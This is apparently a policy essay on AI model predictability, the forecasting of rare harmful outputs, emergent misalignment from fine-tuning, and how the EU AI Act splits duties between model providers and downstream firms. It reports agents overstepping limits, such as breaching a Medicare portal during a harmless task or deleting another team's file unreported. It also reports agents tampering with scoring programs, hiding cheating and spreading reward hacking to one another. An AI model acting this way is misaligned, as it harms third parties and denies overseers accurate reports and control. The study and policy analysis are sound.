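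- Agents adopted goals from one another.

A research model "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol" led the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol itself played a smaller role, so scale doesn't explain the models' different roles.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Testing the agents one at a time would have missed their effect on each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured a similar effect in experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The difference came from what the agents had seen.

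Outside investigators had only a partial view of the attack. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. METR (2026) adds that some of the agents' communication was missing from the data. The investigators also had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they had to leave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable.

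An OpenAI agent breached the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal while working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). It accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). This happened on 18 June, and OpenAI notified the agency responsible on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

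Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave in ordinary use as they did in the four incidents, because users don't normally tell them to carry out a cyberattack. But nobody asked for a cyberattack in the Medicare case or the fitness-class case. Both agents had a harmless goal and enough skill to achieve it by means that were off limits.

That skill is the best argument for a link between unpredictability and scale. GPT-3 could not have broken into a government portal, however badly OpenAI had trained it. More capable models can do more things their makers don't expect, and those things can do more damage. Incidents alone can't show whether more capable models do so more often.

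### Why rare behaviour appears only after release

Some unexpected responses appear simply because many people use a model. A response that occurs once in a million queries will occur about 1,000 times in a billion. A tester who tries 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of seeing it, and would need about three million for a 95% chance. If the benefits chatbot answers 200 questions a day, there is about a 7% chance of it giving such a response in its first year. These figures depend on the number of queries and would be the same for a model of any size.

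*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict rare harmful responses from a small test. A query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another run, so the method estimates the probability of a harmful response to each query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the model's token probabilities. Even if every answer in the test was safe, some queries will have a higher probability of a harmful response than others.

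Much of the risk comes from the few worst queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of a harmful response that only one query in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the figure for the worst query among $n$. For large $n$, the researchers assume that

$$-\ln Q(n) = k\,n^{-d}$$

where $k$ and $d$ are positive constants, which they estimate from the ten worst queries in the test. The formula has the same shape as the ones that forecast test scores from training compute, with the number of queries in place of FLOP.

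In this invented example, a tester has measured the first two rows. The value of $-\ln Q$ falls by a quarter between them, so the formula predicts that it will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | $-\ln Q$ | Chance of a harmful response to the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
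| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using queries that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, since a true risk of 1% could be forecast as anything from 0.1% to 10%. However, across a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the worst query's risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

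A second experiment more closely matches the situation of downstream providers. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those a firm might write for its own product, such as a sales or medical assistant with a particular personality. They forecast whether any of these would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, for example one that gave the model more power. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely choice, which is when a provider would most need a forecast.

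The largest deployments in the study were about 1,000 times the size of the test, far short of a billion queries. The test queries also came from the same source as the later ones, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers change their methods. The tester also has to know what to look for. The method might have helped OpenAI estimate how often GPT-4o would flatter people, if OpenAI had thought of measuring flattery, but Anthropic could not have used it to foresee problems with a type of exercise that nobody had tried.

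### Cheating rates on a common test

Comparing models requires giving them the same tasks and counting every run, including the uneventful ones. The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which does this for cheating by agents. The test has 25 scenarios, and cheating includes tampering with the scoring program or crossing a boundary to reach a goal. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting it.

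| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable parameters | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This ordering doesn't fit the claim that larger models are less predictable. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two highest scorers on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, are among the models that cheat least. The model with the highest rate is from Google's Flash line, a name the company has used for its faster, cheaper models. The comparison with size is indirect because these companies have not published the models' training compute. The small differences near the top may also be due to chance, as the confidence interval for Claude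 Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

A model's developer is a better guide to its ranking than its capability is, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic take the first seven places. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* finds no correlation between capability and attempts to cheat, and attributes much of the difference between models to training techniques. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI ran three OpenAI models 475 times each and found similar rates of attempted cheating, with 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

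In other tests, newer models did worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other model it had publicly tested. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, with some of its safeguards switched off, took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A low rate of such behaviour on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

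Instructions also affect how models behave. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking tasks. Strict warnings against cheating reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased it in four of the models.

A high rate of cheating is also different from unpredictability. A firm that gives tasks like Gray Swan's to Gemini 3.8 Flash should expect cheating and check everything. With GPT-6.2 Astra, more than 99 checks in 100 would find nothing wrong, and the firm might reasonably stop checking. If it ran 10,000 such tasks a year, about 80 would still involve cheating. The firm could not reliably find them by asking the model, because the models in AISI's tests did not consistently admit to what they had done.

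## Who can foresee the risk: model providers or those who build on their models

A firm that cannot tell which of its agent's runs involved cheating can accept the risk, stop using the agent, or rely on the model's provider to prevent the cheating. People who want legal duties for providers think most firms have little choice but to rely on the provider. Their argument starts from unpredictability, but much of it is about access, cost and control, and those parts could hold even if large models were as predictable as small ones.

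### The argument step by step

In full, the argument has five steps:

1. Larger models do things that their developers did not expect. The surprise can be a bad capability forecast or unanticipated behaviour in use. A law that treats large models more strictly for this reason also needs surprises to become more common, or worse, as models grow.
2. Businesses that build on a model cannot inspect it or retrain it to remove a problem. This bears on error location and behaviour in use, because the firm knows less about the model than the provider does.
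3. One flaw in a model reaches every product that uses it. This step needs no unpredictability at all. A bias that appears on every run will spread more reliably than an error that comes and goes.
4. Providers can find and correct flaws at the lowest cost. For this to be true, at least some flaws have to be *predictable*, in the sense that a provider can locate them by testing or notice them in use.
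5. The law should therefore place duties on providers.

Run-to-run variation plays almost no part, perhaps because a firm can measure it without anyone's help by asking the same question many times.

If models surprise their developers, it is harder to claim that developers can easily correct them. A provider could not have removed a behaviour before release if no test would have revealed it. An argument that relies on both claims works best for behaviour that is hard to predict but fairly easy to find once someone looks for it. GPT-4o's flattery is an example, since OpenAI could have built a test for it.

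### How the policy papers argue for provider duties

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, based duties on the purpose a company intended for its AI system. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) explains that a model like GPT-3 has no intended purpose, so the draft did not fit it. A firm that used such a model for a high-risk job, such as screening job applicants, would have had to meet the requirements itself.

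In its May 2022 brief, the Future of Life Institute objected that these systems often "surprise even their own developers". Its example was GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to process ordinary language but which turned out to write simple computer programs too. That ability was unforeseen but harmless. The brief's harmful examples include a bias against Muslims and leaks of personal data. A tester could have measured the bias in advance, so it is better evidence that providers can find flaws than that models surprise them.

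The institute also argued that a single failure could affect hundreds of products, and that developers can best estimate how people will use and misuse their systems, though nobody can foresee every use. It wanted outside experts to assess general-purpose systems before release and providers to keep checking for new risks afterwards. The brief shows how quickly training compute was growing but gives no evidence that models behaved more unexpectedly as it grew.

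ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, made a different point, which the institute repeats. If the law exempted developers, small firms might find compliance too expensive or even technically impossible, and could lose access to the best models. A firm could also be fully responsible for damage that a model caused and have no redress against its developer. This would be just as unfair if the model were perfectly predictable but its developer kept the necessary information secret. ALLAI's *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024) does raise unpredictability, warning that large models can "fail unexpectedly" and pass the harm on to countless applications.

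In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Kak, Myers West and colleagues (2023) relied even less on the claim that models behave unexpectedly. They argued that many harms come from the data and design that a developer chooses. A downstream firm usually cannot see the training data or find out what the developer left untested, and it cannot fix these problems in its own product. They concluded that developers should have to check their models before release, whether or not they can foresee how people will use the models. More than 50 organisations and individuals signed the brief, according to the AI Now Institute, where Kak and Myers West worked.

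Kak and colleagues still wanted downstream firms to answer for the setting in which they use a model. But they opposed a draft exemption for developers whose instructions excluded high-risk uses, because it would have let developers shift all the responsibility to firms with fewer resources by adding a sentence to a manual. They wanted the law to cover not just large models but even statistical models that an agency might adapt to allocate welfare benefits.

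In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, during development or after release, and go unnoticed. They called this the "unexpected capabilities problem" and made it central to their paper. They cited abrupt jumps in test scores, whose meaning researchers dispute, and noted that no one can test a model on everything it might be able to do. They added that a model's abilities can change after release. Users discovered that language models solve more problems when told to reason step by step, and tools such as search engines extend what a model can do. Years after GPT-3's release, one user found that the text "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

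Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules for known users in a few sensitive sectors would miss unexpected users, including criminals. That is a good reason to regulate developers as well. But users produced several of these surprises after the developer had released the model. Such cases support a duty to keep monitoring a model after release more than they support the claim that its developer could have foreseen the risk.

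*Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), from the think tank The Future Society, proposed three tiers of duties. The full set would have applied to about 10 providers of cutting-edge models, a smaller set to about 14 providers of other general-purpose models (six of them also in the top tier), and the smallest to more than 400 providers of generative AI systems. It sorted models by how general their capabilities are, which is different from how hard they are to predict, and suggested training compute as a stand-in for generality until there was a better measure.

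### What providers promise their customers

Some people argued that the law should regulate only finished products. Firms that had to meet safety standards would then buy models only from providers that gave them enough information and guarantees, which would push providers to offer both. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) examined the terms of use of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI, and its evidence suggests that this was not happening.

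All five companies offered their services "as is", refused to guarantee quality, reliability or accuracy, and excluded liability for most kinds of damage. At least four capped what they would pay at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid. Anthropic went furthest by requiring businesses that connected their software to its models to compensate it for almost any claim related to that access, even if the businesses had followed its terms.

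Suppose that the benefits chatbot gave 300 families wrong advice and the county office made the firm pay for the damage. Under terms like these, the firm could have recovered no more than a small fixed sum or its own fees from the provider. Under Anthropic's, it might have had to cover Anthropic's costs as well. (Consumer law overrides such clauses in some countries, but it is less likely to help one business against another.)

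These terms date from October 2023, and the companies may have changed them since. They are good evidence that small firms were not getting guarantees by bargaining, but weaker evidence about who could foresee a failure. A seller that understands its product well may still refuse to guarantee it, to avoid paying claims.

A firm can learn a good deal about a model's errors without access to its internals. The statistical method that predicts success question by question, for example, does not require such access. The six-person firm could also test the chatbot on questions from real claimants. Testing takes money and staff, and the results are useful only as long as the model stays the same.

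Boine and Rolnick argue that a model often doesn't stay the same after it is tested, and that a test of accuracy in a particular setting will probably be out of date the next day. They don't measure this, and "the next day" is surely too strong for most models. But the GPT-4o update changed the model's manner without changing its name, and guessing rates have moved sharply between OpenAI's releases. Even a fixed version protects a firm only until the provider withdraws it. The provider has a clear advantage here because it knows a change is coming and can compare the two versions before any customer sees the new one.

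### Fine-tuning with unexpected results

Many downstream firms *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on examples of the job they want it to do. They can do this with a model whose parameters anyone can download, or through an online service such as OpenAI's, without getting access to the parameters. But they may not be able to foresee what else the extra training will change.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. Some answers expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers.

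The size of the effect depended on which questions were asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the headline rate of 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected after seeing interesting answers to them. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously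 wrong advice, which is worrying for a firm that has to check its training examples by eye, because subtle errors are easier to miss.

Wang and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and found a pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Suppressing it reduced the misalignment, and it could sometimes be detected before the misalignment showed in the model's answers. A provider could check its customers' fine-tuned models for this pattern, but a customer with only online access could not. Repair was easier, since training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code.

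Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether the effect was general. They fine-tuned two versions each of GPT-4o and 12 models with downloadable parameters, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and compared how the two versions completed 240 unrelated sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

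The researchers fine-tuned each of the 12 models with two different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion, became misaligned both times. Three others did so once. Across all 13 models, the correlation between parameter count and the severity of the effect was 0.67. When the researchers repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice, all 12 models they tried became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

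This supports the claim that larger models surprise people more, but only in one situation. The correlation for code depends heavily on a few models with around 200 billion parameters or more. OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size, so the researchers used an outside estimate. With a correlation of 0.67, size accounts for less than half of the differences between models (0.67² is 0.45).

A careful firm could often have avoided the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during the coding exercise and found that, on average, an affected model had learned 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared. OpenAI's service gave customers no such copies of GPT-4o, so the researchers instead reduced its learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the parameters, to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance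 on the task. With medical advice, the misalignment appeared much earlier, and stopping training early enough to avoid it meant losing more than a tenth of the task performance.

To use either remedy, a firm has to know that the problem exists and test for it with questions unrelated to the model's new job. A firm that checked only whether the model did that job well would miss the problem.

Few firms would deliberately train a model on insecure code or reckless medical advice, though. When Wang and colleagues used data that people had written naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to ordinary business use. They wrote 1,000 harmless questions and answers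 with an AI model's help, translated them into eight other languages, and used each version to fine-tune six small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters). They then tested how often the models complied with 440 harmful requests.

The results differed by language and by model. After training in Portuguese, one of Google's Gemma models complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. The same model hardly changed after training in English. Some Qwen models became less compliant. The larger models in the study generally changed less than the smallest ones, so the study does not support the idea that larger models behave less predictably. Given the differences between languages, the six-person firm could miss a serious change if it fine-tuned its chatbot for Spanish speakers and repeated only its English safety tests.

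The provider in such a case knows how it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and the firm knows it is about to add a thousand Spanish answers about food assistance. Neither knows enough to foresee the result, though either could discover it by testing the finished chatbot in Spanish.

### The case for regulating uses

If the benefits chatbot gets one rule wrong, a family could lose its food money, while the same mistake in a pub quiz would harm nobody. Because the harm depends on how the model is used, the people who chose the use know most about how much harm an error can do. The firm and the county office know the benefits rules, how many claimants struggle with English, and whether a caseworker checks the answers. A provider with customers in every industry cannot know all this, and may not know that the chatbot exists.

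Supporters of provider duties concede that providers have limited ability to foresee downstream risks. Anderljung and colleagues write that the harm a model does may depend almost entirely on "context that is not visible during model development". The ability to write advertising copy is useful to a company but harmful when propagandists use it, and a developer cannot remove one use without damaging the other. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) likewise says that harmfulness depends heavily on context, not just on the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, add that the original developers often lack knowledge of particular sectors and cannot predict the risks of every modification.

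Unpredictability may even be a reason not to place duties on providers. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed requiring developers to achieve "appropriate levels" of predictability. Boine and Rolnick call this impossible today, because nobody can trace exactly how a model turns an input into an output, and no tester can try every input in every context. If they are right, neither the provider nor the firm can predict what the model will do, and their shared ignorance cannot explain why only one of them should bear the duty. One could argue that the firm should bear it, because it chose to put a system that nobody can predict in front of people who depend on the answers, when it could have given them a searchable list of rules or a caseworker's phone number.

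(Boine and Rolnick themselves draw the opposite conclusion. They think that lawmakers should set the standard and that companies should release systems only after proving them safe. By their own account of the technology, no general-purpose model of the time could have passed.)

Some legal scholars object on principle to imposing duties on models in general. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it aims to make its rules stricter as the risk rises. Both probability and severity are hard to estimate without a particular use in mind. A law that imposes general duties may therefore burden a model used mostly for writing poems as heavily as one that advises on benefits. On this view, such a law regulates a technology when it should regulate what people do with it, and it ignores what they lose if a useful model becomes more expensive or never arrives.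 The objection is stronger for less predictable models, because a danger that nobody can describe or quantify isn't a risk as the Act defines it.

### Duties that do not depend on a forecast

The objection from shared ignorance is right about one kind of duty. A provider cannot guarantee how its model will behave in uses it has never seen. But other duties require much less foresight:

- To test a model before release, the provider has to decide what to look for, and some of the problems have to show up.
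- To monitor it afterwards, the provider has to be able to see how people use it.
- To report an incident, it only has to notice the incident and tell the people affected.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed duties of this sort, including outside scrutiny before release and a new risk assessment whenever important information emerges. These duties become more valuable as forecasts get worse. OpenAI told the agency responsible 12 weeks after one of the company's agents entered the Australian Medicare portal. Depending on when OpenAI found out, a strict reporting duty could have shortened that delay even if nobody had foreseen the breach.

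The argument also works if the provider can foresee or find only some problems more cheaply than its customers can. If 300 firms each spend $20,000 on the same test for racial bias, they spend $6 million to learn what the provider could have learned for $20,000. If the provider ran the test, each firm would still have to test its own product, but it could concentrate on the questions its customers ask. Leaving the testing to end users would be worse still, since people often accept a model's wrong answers as correct.

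Who has the advantage depends on the sense of predictability:

| | What the provider has | What the downstream firm has |
|---|---|---|
| Capability forecasting | Results from its own smaller training runs | Published test scores of earlier models |
| Error location | Large sets of graded answers and access to the model's internals | Its customers' real questions and staff who know the right answers |
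| Run-to-run variation | Control of the servers and settings | The ability to repeat its own tasks and compare the results |
| Behaviour in use | Reports and logs from many customers, if it hosts the model | Complaints and logs from its own product |

The provider has the greatest advantage in detecting rare behaviour, which may never appear in the chatbot's logs but can recur many times across all the provider's customers' queries. The provider of a small model would have the same advantage if the model were popular.

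The objection about risk-based law also overlooks flaws that, as Kak and colleagues argue, stay in a model whatever anyone builds with it. A provider cannot estimate the chance that a particular claimant will lose her benefits, but it can measure how often its model guesses when it lacks the information to answer, or complies with a request for help with a cyberattack. It is reasonable to give providers duties about such properties without a list of uses, but it would be unreasonable to require them to prevent every harm in every product.

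The provider and the firm can also share what they know. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, proposed that providers should ask business customers what they intend to do with a model and check from time to time whether they are doing it. Firms would record what their systems do and tell the provider when something goes wrong. Brakel and Uuk recognise that this could let a provider learn commercial secrets from a firm that competes with it.

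Williams and colleagues think rules for the original developers are necessary and should cover the risks of later modification. They would begin with voluntary guidance for the many businesses that modify models, and add legal duties only where a business can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They worry that heavier duties on the original developers could backfire, because a developer that must answer for every modification may forbid most of them. The six-person firm could then lose the fine-tuning service it needs for its Spanish chatbot.

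Downloadable models are harder to fit into this division of labour. Once the firm has its own copy, the provider no longer sees the questions or the answers, and it can't force the firm to install a corrected version. Its duties to monitor and correct the model are then much less effective, so more depends on the tests it runs before release and on what it tells the firm about the results.

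## The EU AI Act: which duties fall on providers and what downstream users receive

The European Union's AI Act writes a version of this division of labour into law. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for AI systems depend on what people will use a system for, while its rules for general-purpose models, as the European Commission explains, apply to the model itself, whatever its use. Lawmakers added the rules for models during the negotiations, when ChatGPT was already in wide use.

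Many people who campaigned for the EU AI Act's rules argued that AI models behave in ways even their makers don't expect, but the final text bases the rules mainly on what a model can do and how many people it reaches.

### How the Act decides which models to cover

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. A recital (an explanatory note that precedes the articles of an EU law) adds that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. How predictably a model behaves does not affect whether it meets this definition.

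The Commission's reason for regulating all such models is that downstream providers need to understand a model well to build on it and to meet their own legal duties. This is close to Kak and colleagues' argument about access, and it would apply equally to a predictable model.

A stricter tier covers models with *systemic risk*. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that can spread widely through the products built on them. A model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models so far. *Recital 111*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases the tier on capability: "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities".

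According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into the stricter tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 111 describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", so the threshold is a proxy for capability, and nothing in the text presents it as a measure of unpredictability.

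Reach can matter even if a model is not among the most capable. When the Commission decides whether to add a model to the tier, it can consider the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access, among other things. Under the criteria in Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A small but popular model could therefore qualify. This fits the evidence that rare behaviour shows up more often as more people use a model, whatever its size.

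Neither the definitions nor Articles 51 to 55 mention unpredictability, but two recitals cover related issues. Recital 111 notes that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better after its release, which concerns both capability forecasting and behaviour in use. Recital 110 lists reliability among many factors that influence systemic risk, and gives unintended problems in controlling a model as an example of such a risk. Neither recital states that these problems get worse as training compute grows.

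The Commission goes slightly further in its questions and answers on the Act, warning that the most advanced models may pose "novel risks" because they push the state of the art. This resembles the best argument that the largest models are harder to forecast, which is that nobody has trained a similar one before. That is a reason to watch whichever models are currently the most advanced, but it stops applying to a model once others have caught up.

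The Act's definition of systemic risk depends partly on predictability. It covers risks that matter because of a model's reach, and also those that matter because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. An effect that nobody could reasonably have foreseen meets the second part of the definition only once it has happened.

Nor does the final Act require model providers to achieve the "appropriate levels" of predictability that the European Parliament had proposed.

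The stricter tier would therefore make legal sense even if larger models were more predictable, provided that more capable models could do more harm.

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives a different reason for the Act as a whole, which is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. A person refused a public benefit may therefore struggle to show that the refusal was unfair. Predicting a model's errors would not solve this problem, because a statistical tool can predict fairly well which questions a model will get wrong without explaining any of its answers.

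### What every provider has to disclose

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must:

- keep technical documentation, including how they tested the model and what they found, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give information about the model to firms that want to build on it;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
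- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Providers must give downstream firms enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use rules, number of parameters, maximum input and output size, the technical means of connecting it to a product, and where the training data came from.

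This list doesn't include test results, error rates or any measure of consistency. The authorities can ask for the results of the provider's evaluations, but the six-person firm has to rely on the Act's general wording about limitations. A provider that took this wording seriously would tell the firm how often its model guesses instead of declining to answer, and which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Another provider could send the items in Annex XII with a few general warnings and argue that this was enough. It may also withhold trade secrets.

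Firms can ask model providers for more information. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* page, for example, lets downstream providers send the company questions about its documentation.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. This exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A firm that downloads a smaller open model can test it, but the Act doesn't entitle the firm to the developer's account of the model's limitations.

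### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

A company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. It usually knows before training ends because it has to reserve the chips in advance, so the trigger is easy to forecast even if nobody can forecast all of the model's capabilities. The company can then try to rebut the presumption that the model poses systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), it has to show from the model's capabilities that there is no such risk.

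Article 55 adds four duties, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that run it from attack.

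Some of these duties could make a model's behaviour less surprising, while others have a different purpose:

| Duty | Which providers | Sense of predictability it could help with |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | All, except for most open-source models | Error location, though only officials see the results |
| Information for downstream firms | All, except for most open-source models | Error location, if the provider includes its test results |
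| Copyright policy and training-content summary | All | None directly |
| Notifying the Commission about training compute | Systemic risk | None, because it reports a planned amount of computation |
| Model evaluation and adversarial testing | Systemic risk | Error location, and behaviour in use that testers think to look for |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks | Systemic risk | Capability forecasting and behaviour in use |
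| Reporting serious incidents | Systemic risk | Behaviour in use |
| Cybersecurity | Systemic risk | None, since a thief could misuse a perfectly predictable model |

No duty on model providers addresses run-to-run variation. The nearest rule is Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust and to perform consistently in those respects. It applies to whoever provides the finished system, so it could fall on the six-person firm, even if the firm doesn't control the servers that cause some of the variation.

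Providers also send incident reports to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities, but Article 55 doesn't require them to tell the firms that use the model. Serious incidents under the Act include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. GPT-4o's flattery would probably not have counted unless it had led to harm of that kind, so a firm affected by a similar update might hear nothing about it.

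### What remains the chatbot firm's job

Suppose the firm adapts its benefits chatbot for a welfare office in an EU country. Under Article 3(68), the firm is a downstream provider. Since 2 August 2026, its chatbot has had to tell people they are dealing with AI. The firm must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxed this staff requirement because of the burden on small companies.

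The firm's other duties depend on whether the chatbot is *high-risk*, the Act's term for systems used in certain sensitive areas. These include systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. A chatbot that only explains published rules is probably not high-risk, while one that assesses claimants and passes the results to the office probably is. The classification is less clear for a chatbot that tells a woman whether she will lose her food assistance, and it may depend on what the firm says the product is for.

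If the chatbot is high-risk, the firm must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. According to *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), the welfare office, as the deployer, would have to supervise the system, monitor its performance, keep the logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it poses a risk. In some cases the office must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before it starts using the system.

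Teichmann argues that the Act assigns duties to whoever can foresee a harm and control its cause. As evidence, he cites a requirement to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes". He attributes it to Article 53, which covers model providers, but the phrase comes from Annex IV, which lists the documentation required for high-risk systems. Annex IV also requires the expected accuracy, including for particular groups of people. If the chatbot is high-risk, the six-person firm must therefore document how accurate it is for claimants with poor English, but the model's provider has no equally specific duty to give the firm figures it could start from.

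These high-risk rules don't apply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards were late, and so were many of the national bodies that are supposed to check compliance. Until the rules apply, the firm's main duty to the claimant under the AI Act is to tell her that she is talking to a machine, although other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

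### When changing a model makes a firm its provider

A firm that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission writes in its *General FAQ* that not every modification should have this effect. In non-binding guidelines from July 2025, the Commission proposed treating a firm as a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model.

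Few downstream firms will come anywhere near that. Suppose the six-person firm fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, at a cost of about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It uses 1,000 questions and answers of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, so it trains on 1.5 million tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the compute is

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{6}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP},$$

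which is one ten-millionth of the original amount. To reach a third, the firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens.

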